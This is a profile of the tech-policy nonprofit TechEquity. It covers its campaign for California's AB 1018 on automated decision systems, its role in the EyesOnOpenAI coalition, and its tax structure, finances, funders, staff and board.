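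Louis lived in Massachusetts, as Planetizen's *Tenant Screening* notes, so a California law wouldn't have helped her. In California, under AB 1018, the management company would have had to tell her it was using the software, possibly through a general notice on its website. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have had to give her a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. She could then have asked which of her characteristics the system had measured, where the data came from, what had counted most and whether a human had looked at the result.

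If the company had more than 25 employees, it would have had to hear her appeal, review her references, and either fix the decision or explain why not. It could still have said no, and it would have had 30 business days, about six weeks, to review the appeal. Few landlords hold an apartment empty for that long. The appeal would have been more useful to someone whose record contained an error that would follow them to the next application. Many small landlords wouldn't have had to offer an appeal.

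### The sponsors and CalChamber

TechEquity Action and its allies argued that these systems are already used to decide who gets housing, credit and medical care, and that some discriminate. They cited lending models that were twice as likely to turn down Black applicants as white applicants with the same financial profile, and health care software that underestimated how sick Black patients were. They wanted companies to find such problems before using a tool on the public, and they wanted people to know enough about a decision to contest it.

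The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a large business coalition against the bill. In *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), CalChamber argued that discrimination by algorithm is already illegal because civil rights law applies whatever technology is used. It also pointed out that human decisions have a long history of bias and are harder to trace than a computer's. If the law made software too risky to use, businesses would go back to human judgment, and applicants might be no better off.

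The point about human bias is fair, because a screening tool should be compared with real landlords rather than an ideal one. The argument from existing law is less convincing. A renter can only bring a discrimination claim if she has reason to suspect discrimination, and most renters TechEquity surveyed couldn't name the company that had screened them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies AI at UC Berkeley and has tested algorithms for bias, told CalMatters (2025) that people can't appeal or contest a decision without knowing that software was involved. She also doubted that state agencies had the resources to enforce the bill.

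CalChamber's other main complaint was about the bill's scope. It wanted the bill to cover only systems that replace human decisions, not those that assist them. It said the mid-2025 draft might apply to an appointment calendar or to software that indicates when a business is ready to expand. Later amendments dealt with most of these examples by limiting the bill to systems that evaluate a person or predict something about them. But exempting every tool that only "assists" would have created a very large loophole. A landlord who accepts each recommendation with a click is still formally making the decision, and over a third of the landlords in TechEquity's survey followed recommendations without further review.

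CalChamber objected to the cost of outside audits, because there were few qualified auditors and they could charge what they liked. It also objected to penalties where nobody had suffered harm, and to having several enforcers who might interpret the law differently. It asked for an exemption for businesses with 100 or fewer employees. It also wanted lawmakers to delete every notice and appeal requirement, which would have left a bill in which companies assessed their own systems.

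### Pause, narrowing and defeat

The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, and the bill cleared two Senate committees. By September it had more than 70 opponents, including Kaiser Permanente, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. The council estimated the bill's cost at up to $300 million a year and feared that courts would lose the software they use to assess defendants before trial. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Nvidia, ran video ads against the bill.

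Samantha Gordon, by then TechEquity's chief program officer, told CalMatters that she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill AB 1018 that week than she had ever seen opposing any other AI bill. She thought it could have passed anyway. On September 12, the day before the legislature finished for the year, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) described this as a pause for more talks with interested parties and the governor's office. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay more to the industry. Both explanations are probably right, since Bauer-Kahan would have had little reason to wait a year if she had a safe majority and the governor's support.

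The bill sat on the Senate's inactive file until August 21, 2026, ten days before the end of the session. Amendments that day removed the impact assessments and audits, dropped categories of decisions such as pretrial release and sentencing, and exempted many health care providers. A week later, further amendments removed state agencies from the bill and made the attorney general the only enforcer. Until 2030, he would generally have had to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

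These were big concessions, but several did not address what business wanted most. CalChamber had been more willing to accept self-assessments than notices and appeals, but the amendments removed the assessments and kept the notices and appeals. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) listed the industry's first priority as limiting the bill to high-risk tools that replace humans, and its second as eliminating the notices and appeal rights. CalChamber urged senators to vote no. It also demanded a single enforcer and a 60-day period to fix violations, and the August 28 amendments provided both. Two days later, CalChamber, Kaiser and the Judicial Council were still listed as opponents.

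The final, narrower bill no longer required companies to show that their tools were safe, which had been central to TechEquity's second principle. The Senate's analysis of August 30 still quoted a letter in which supporters promised that developers and deployers would test for discriminatory outcomes, though the bill no longer required them to. The analysis named TechEquity Action as the only sponsor and listed SEIU California, a co-sponsor in the previous analysis, as a supporter.

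AB 1018 never got a vote on the Senate floor. Its official history ends on August 30, when the Senate placed it in line for a final vote with one day of the session left. The California Hospital Association's tracker entry, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan, D-San Ramon)*, states that the bill missed the deadline and is dead. The CalMatters page still lists it as "in progress", but a bill can't carry over from the second year of a two-year session.

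A narrower bill on automated decisions at work, SB 947, did become law on September 30, 2026, after a campaign by labor unions (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and requires a human to corroborate the result when they rely primarily on one (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

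### EyesOnOpenAI

TechEquity's concern with concentrated power also led it to take part in EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits and other groups that wanted the state to police the restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would give up that control. In April 2025 the coalition petitioned California's attorney general, who oversees charitable assets in the state, to intervene.

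OpenAI maintained that its plans would strengthen the nonprofit. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received a stake of about 26 percent.

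This was a better result for the coalition than the original plan. It's hard to say how much the petition contributed, because former OpenAI employees and Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had also fought the change. The foundation may have less control in practice than it does formally, because at the time of the restructuring almost all of its directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

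## Legal structure, staff, board and funding

TechEquity and TechEquity Action, which sponsored AB 1018, are separate nonprofits. They have separate finances and are subject to very different tax rules. Both date from 2020, have Bracy as chief executive, and use the same post office box in Martinez, northeast of Oakland.

### The charity and TechEquity Action

TechEquity is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it can't support or oppose political candidates and can spend only a limited amount on lobbying.

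The limit depends on the charity's total spending for the year. It is 20 percent of the first $500,000, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest. In its filing for fiscal 2025, which ended on June 30, 2025, TechEquity Collaborative reported spending $2,903,733, so its limit was:

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $70,187 = $295,187

TechEquity reported spending $53,098 on lobbying, less than a fifth of the limit. It spent most of this urging the public to contact lawmakers and only $7,706 lobbying lawmakers directly, even though AB 1018 went through the Assembly that year. Tax rules define lobbying narrowly, as trying to influence particular legislation. Surveys and nonpartisan research generally don't count, so TechEquity can do most of its policy work without getting near the limit.

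TechEquity Action is a "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4). It can lobby without limit for its purposes and do some election campaigning, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. In fiscal 2023 it had no employees, took in $335,714 in contributions and spent $91,292, according to Cause IQ's *Techequity Action*. It did not pay Bracy or its other two officers. It ended that year with $96,642 in assets, much less than the year's surplus, so it probably started the year in debt.

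TechEquity Action described its program that year as making grants to support research on housing technology and contract work, which are the charity's projects. A lobbying group can give money to a charity fairly freely, but a charity that gives money to a lobbying group must make sure the group uses it for charitable purposes, and any lobbying the charity pays for counts toward its own limit.

Those figures predate AB 1018, so they don't show what TechEquity Action spent on the bill. Without employees of its own, it would have had to hire lobbyists or use the charity's staff. The charity reported no related organizations in fiscal 2025. That may well be correct, because the tax agency's test is whether one organization controls the other or the same people control both, and sharing a chief executive isn't enough by itself.

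### Who held the money before 2020

TechEquity was active for about four years before its present corporation was formed. A project without its own corporation usually relies on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts grants for it and keeps its accounts. TechEquity's fiscal sponsor, if it had one, is not known.

InfluenceWatch's *TechEquity Collaborative*, a critical profile on a site that tracks left-leaning groups, lists $680,000 in 2019 and 2020 from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Facebook co-founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan. The profile also lists grants from the Walter and Elise Haas Fund starting in 2018. Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2019) named TechEquity as one of its housing partners.

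The new corporation seems to have taken over late in 2020. Its first filing shows $19,290 in pay for Bracy, compared with $170,000 the following year, according to ProPublica's *Techequity Collaborative*. Charities report their officers' pay by calendar year, so the smaller figure probably covers the last six weeks or so of 2020. Ford Foundation's *For the Work and Labor Initiative* shows that the foundation approved $225,000 for TechEquity's labor work that December.

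The corporation also appears to have started with no net assets, because its net assets at the end of the first year equaled that year's surplus. If the previous host had money left over, it was either transferred as revenue during the year or never transferred.

### Revenue, spending and the 2024 surplus

TechEquity's revenue nearly tripled between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2025, and its spending more than tripled.

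| Fiscal year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.00m | $0.92m | $0.08m | $0.08m |
| 2022 | $2.25m | $1.86m | $0.39m | $0.75m |
| 2023 | $2.22m | $2.06m | $0.16m | $0.91m |
| 2024 | $4.62m | $2.15m | $2.47m | $3.39m |
| 2025 | $2.77m | $2.90m | –$0.13m | $3.25m |

The first year's figures are slightly uncertain. InfluenceWatch reports $1.08 million in revenue and $0.93 million in spending, but Cause IQ's *TechEquity Collaborative* lists two tax returns for that year, so TechEquity probably corrected the first one.

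In fiscal 2024 TechEquity's revenue was more than twice its spending, but the $2.47 million difference was not all spare money. A nonprofit generally has to count a firm multiyear grant as revenue when the funder commits to it, even if the money arrives over several years. In April 2024 the Ford Foundation approved $1.6 million for the period from January 2024 to December 2027, according to its *General support and core support for institutional strengthening*. The grant equaled more than a third of TechEquity's fiscal 2024 revenue.

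At the end of that June, TechEquity Collaborative had not yet received $2.36 million in grants and pledges. It had $3.39 million in net assets, but only $9,080 of that was free of donor restrictions, enough to cover about a day and a half of operating expenses.

Some restricted grants can only pay for a particular project. Others are for general support but count as restricted because they are meant for future years, and TechEquity can spend them on almost anything once those years come. The organization was therefore not about to close, but it had very little unrestricted money to fall back on if a funder left or a project ran over budget.

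TechEquity received much of the promised money in fiscal 2025. The amount it was still owed in grants fell by $1.28 million, and its cash rose by almost the same amount, to $2.26 million. Unrestricted net assets rose to $299,559, enough to cover five or six weeks of spending. The small deficit that year is not alarming, because TechEquity was partly spending grants it had counted as revenue the year before.

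### Programs and administration

In fiscal 2025 TechEquity attributed 57 percent of its spending to programs, 41 percent to management and 2 percent to fundraising. In fiscal 2024 the split was 52, 45 and 3 percent. The management shares are high, and both program shares are below the 65 percent minimum set by the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, a standards group for American charities.

The figures partly reflect bookkeeping, though. In fiscal 2025, TechEquity divided salaries, payroll taxes, benefits and pensions in almost identical proportions, with about 49 percent going to programs, which suggests it applied one formula to the whole payroll. A group of 17 people who publish surveys and campaign for bills probably doesn't spend half its time on administration.

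Part of the 2025 increase in programs' share of spending came from a change in how TechEquity classified its accounting fees. It counted all of them as management expenses in fiscal 2024 but assigned 80 percent to programs a year later. Without that change, programs' share would have been about 54 or 55 percent.

Pay and benefits made up nearly three quarters of spending. TechEquity spent $6,383 on premises, so it evidently has no sizable office. Its largest contractor was Ethical Ventures Group, an Australian firm that received $127,048 for surveys, research and data.

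### Foundations and tech fortunes

Ford is the largest funder whose grants are public, with at least $3.9 million in awards since 2020. After the first labor grant, it gave $500,000 in 2021 under the title *For core support for the Work and Labor Initiative*, and $788,514 from 2023 under *Core support for the Workforce & Labor work*. The $1.6 million grant of 2024 was for general support and strengthening the institution. In October 2025, Ford added $800,000 to last until August 2027, according to the foundation's *General support and Core support for TechEquity’s labor initiative*.

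MacArthur, which published the interview with Bracy about contract workers, has awarded $1.41 million since 2022. Most of it is general support: $400,000 over two years from 2022 and $800,000 over three years from 2024. The smaller awards in MacArthur Foundation's *TechEquity Collaborative* show how it also backed the move into AI policy:

- $50,000 for a tool to track legislation (2023)
- $19,000 for a summit on AI policy in California (2023)
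- $50,000 for an event to teach lawmakers and their staff about AI (2024)
- $45,000 for opinion polling and testing messages (2024)

Several other foundations funded particular projects. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $250,000 in each of three years, first for the contract worker project, then for work on algorithmic bias in housing, and then for a public dataset on rents and research into pricing algorithms. The James Irvine Foundation gave $400,000 in 2024 for "Fair Work in California". These amounts come from Granted AI's *Techequity Collaborative*, which puts total foundation grants at $5.1 million. That total is probably too high, because the list appears to repeat several grants, including a $325,000 grant from the W.K. Kellogg Foundation that InfluenceWatch counts once.

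The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's contribution is less clear. InfluenceWatch lists $255,000 from it but gives the dates as "2000 to 2002", most likely a misprint for 2020 to 2022. Impala's *TechEquity Collaborative* lists the foundation first among TechEquity's funders in 2024 and puts that year's largest grant at more than $650,000, but doesn't identify who gave it. It may have come from the community foundation, since Granted AI lists Ford's two payments that year at about $400,000 each.

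Community foundations and Fidelity's charitable gift fund, which is also on Impala's list of funders, often pass on gifts from individual donors who choose the recipient. These donors can stay anonymous, and in Silicon Valley some of them could easily be tech executives.

These records list no grants from technology companies, but the public version of a charity's tax return omits donors' names, so a company could have given money without appearing in them. Fees for services never exceeded $59,000 in a year and would have been a small part of TechEquity's funding even if companies paid all of them.

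Money that people made in technology has mattered much more to TechEquity. Besides the Chan Zuckerberg grants, it received $150,000 in 2023 to build a California campaign for responsible AI. That grant came from the foundation of Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. The McGovern Foundation's money comes from the founder of a technology publishing company.

### Can funders influence its positions?

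TechEquity says its institutional funders and the industry representatives it works with "do not have a say" in developing its policy positions. It says it reaches those positions by consulting community partners, expert advisers, its staff and people affected by the issues. The policy does not rule out accepting money from tech companies.

The test a charity must pass to show broad enough support also gives a good measure of how much TechEquity relies on large donors. TechEquity received $12.9 million in support over the five years to June 2025. The test excludes whatever a single donor gave above 2 percent of that total, or about $259,000, which removed $7.6 million, or 58 percent of TechEquity's support. TechEquity's reliance on large donors could be greater, because the cap doesn't apply to grants from other publicly supported charities, such as community foundations. TechEquity still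 passed with 41 percent public support, above the required one third.

Funders can affect what TechEquity works on without having a say in its conclusions. If Ford pays for labor research and McGovern for a rent dataset, TechEquity will do that work. General support from Ford and MacArthur reduces this influence because TechEquity can decide how to spend it, but that money would be hard to replace. There is no evidence that a funder has dictated any of TechEquity's positions, and its criticism of venture capital is unlikely to please donors who made their money from it.

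TechEquity was already studying housing technology in 2021, two years before the Kapor grant and MacArthur's first AI award, so the foundations' interest in AI doesn't prove that they steered TechEquity toward it. They may have funded TechEquity because they liked the direction of its work.

### Staff

TechEquity reported 15 employees in fiscal 2023, 16 in fiscal 2024 and 17 in fiscal 2025. Its latest filing, which Bracy signed in April 2026, lists these senior staff, with pay that includes benefits:

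| Name | Role | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Catherine Bracy | Chief executive | $246,200 |
| Samantha Gordon | Chief program officer | $188,834 |
| Rosita Vivanco | Chief strategy and engagement officer | $170,016 |
| Hannah Holloway | Vice president of programs | $141,319 |
| Megan Abell | Senior director of advocacy | $135,612 |
| Timothy Newman | Senior vice president, labor | $132,866 |
| Marion Wellington | Director of content | $124,818 |
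| Sesoo Igbazua | Senior director of administration and finance | $117,616 |

Bracy's pay was 20 percent higher than in the previous filing. The board reviews her pay each year and compares it with pay at local nonprofits with similar budgets.

Gordon was senior vice president for organizing and advocacy in fiscal 2022 and has been chief program officer since fiscal 2023. Wellington came from a startup that makes software for solar installers, and Abell had organized parents around tech issues at Common Sense Kids Action, according to TechEquity. Igbazua had run finance and operations at two nonprofits, according to TechEquity's *Sesoo Igbazua*. He took over the finances in April 2023, after the chief financial officer, Ian Mogavero, left. TechEquity's filings still describe a chief financial officer reviewing the tax return, but nobody on the list has that title.

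The filings also still include an old mission statement, "to mobilize tech workers and companies". TechEquity Collaborative replaced it in the 2024–2026 strategic plan with one about raising public awareness and advocating for change.

### The board

Caitlyn Fox chairs the board and James Hurd Nixon is its treasurer. The other outside directors in the latest filing are Ifeoma Ozoma, Y-Vonne Hutchinson and Zack Rosen. Bracy is also a director. The outside directors are unpaid and each work about two hours a week.

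Several have direct experience of the industry. Ozoma worked on public policy at Pinterest and later campaigned for the Silenced No More Act, a California law on harassment and discrimination that TechEquity also supported. Hutchinson founded ReadySet, a consultancy that advises companies on diversity.

Rosen co-founded Pantheon, a web hosting company. In its first year as a corporation, TechEquity advised tech companies to back progressive legislation and reported that Pantheon and the delivery company Postmates had endorsed AB 1436, a bill to help renters and homeowners during the pandemic, according to Impala. Pantheon's support is weaker evidence of TechEquity's influence than Postmates', because Rosen was already on TechEquity's board.

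Darrell Jones III, the co-founder who had worked at Clef, was a director from the corporation's first year until April 2025.
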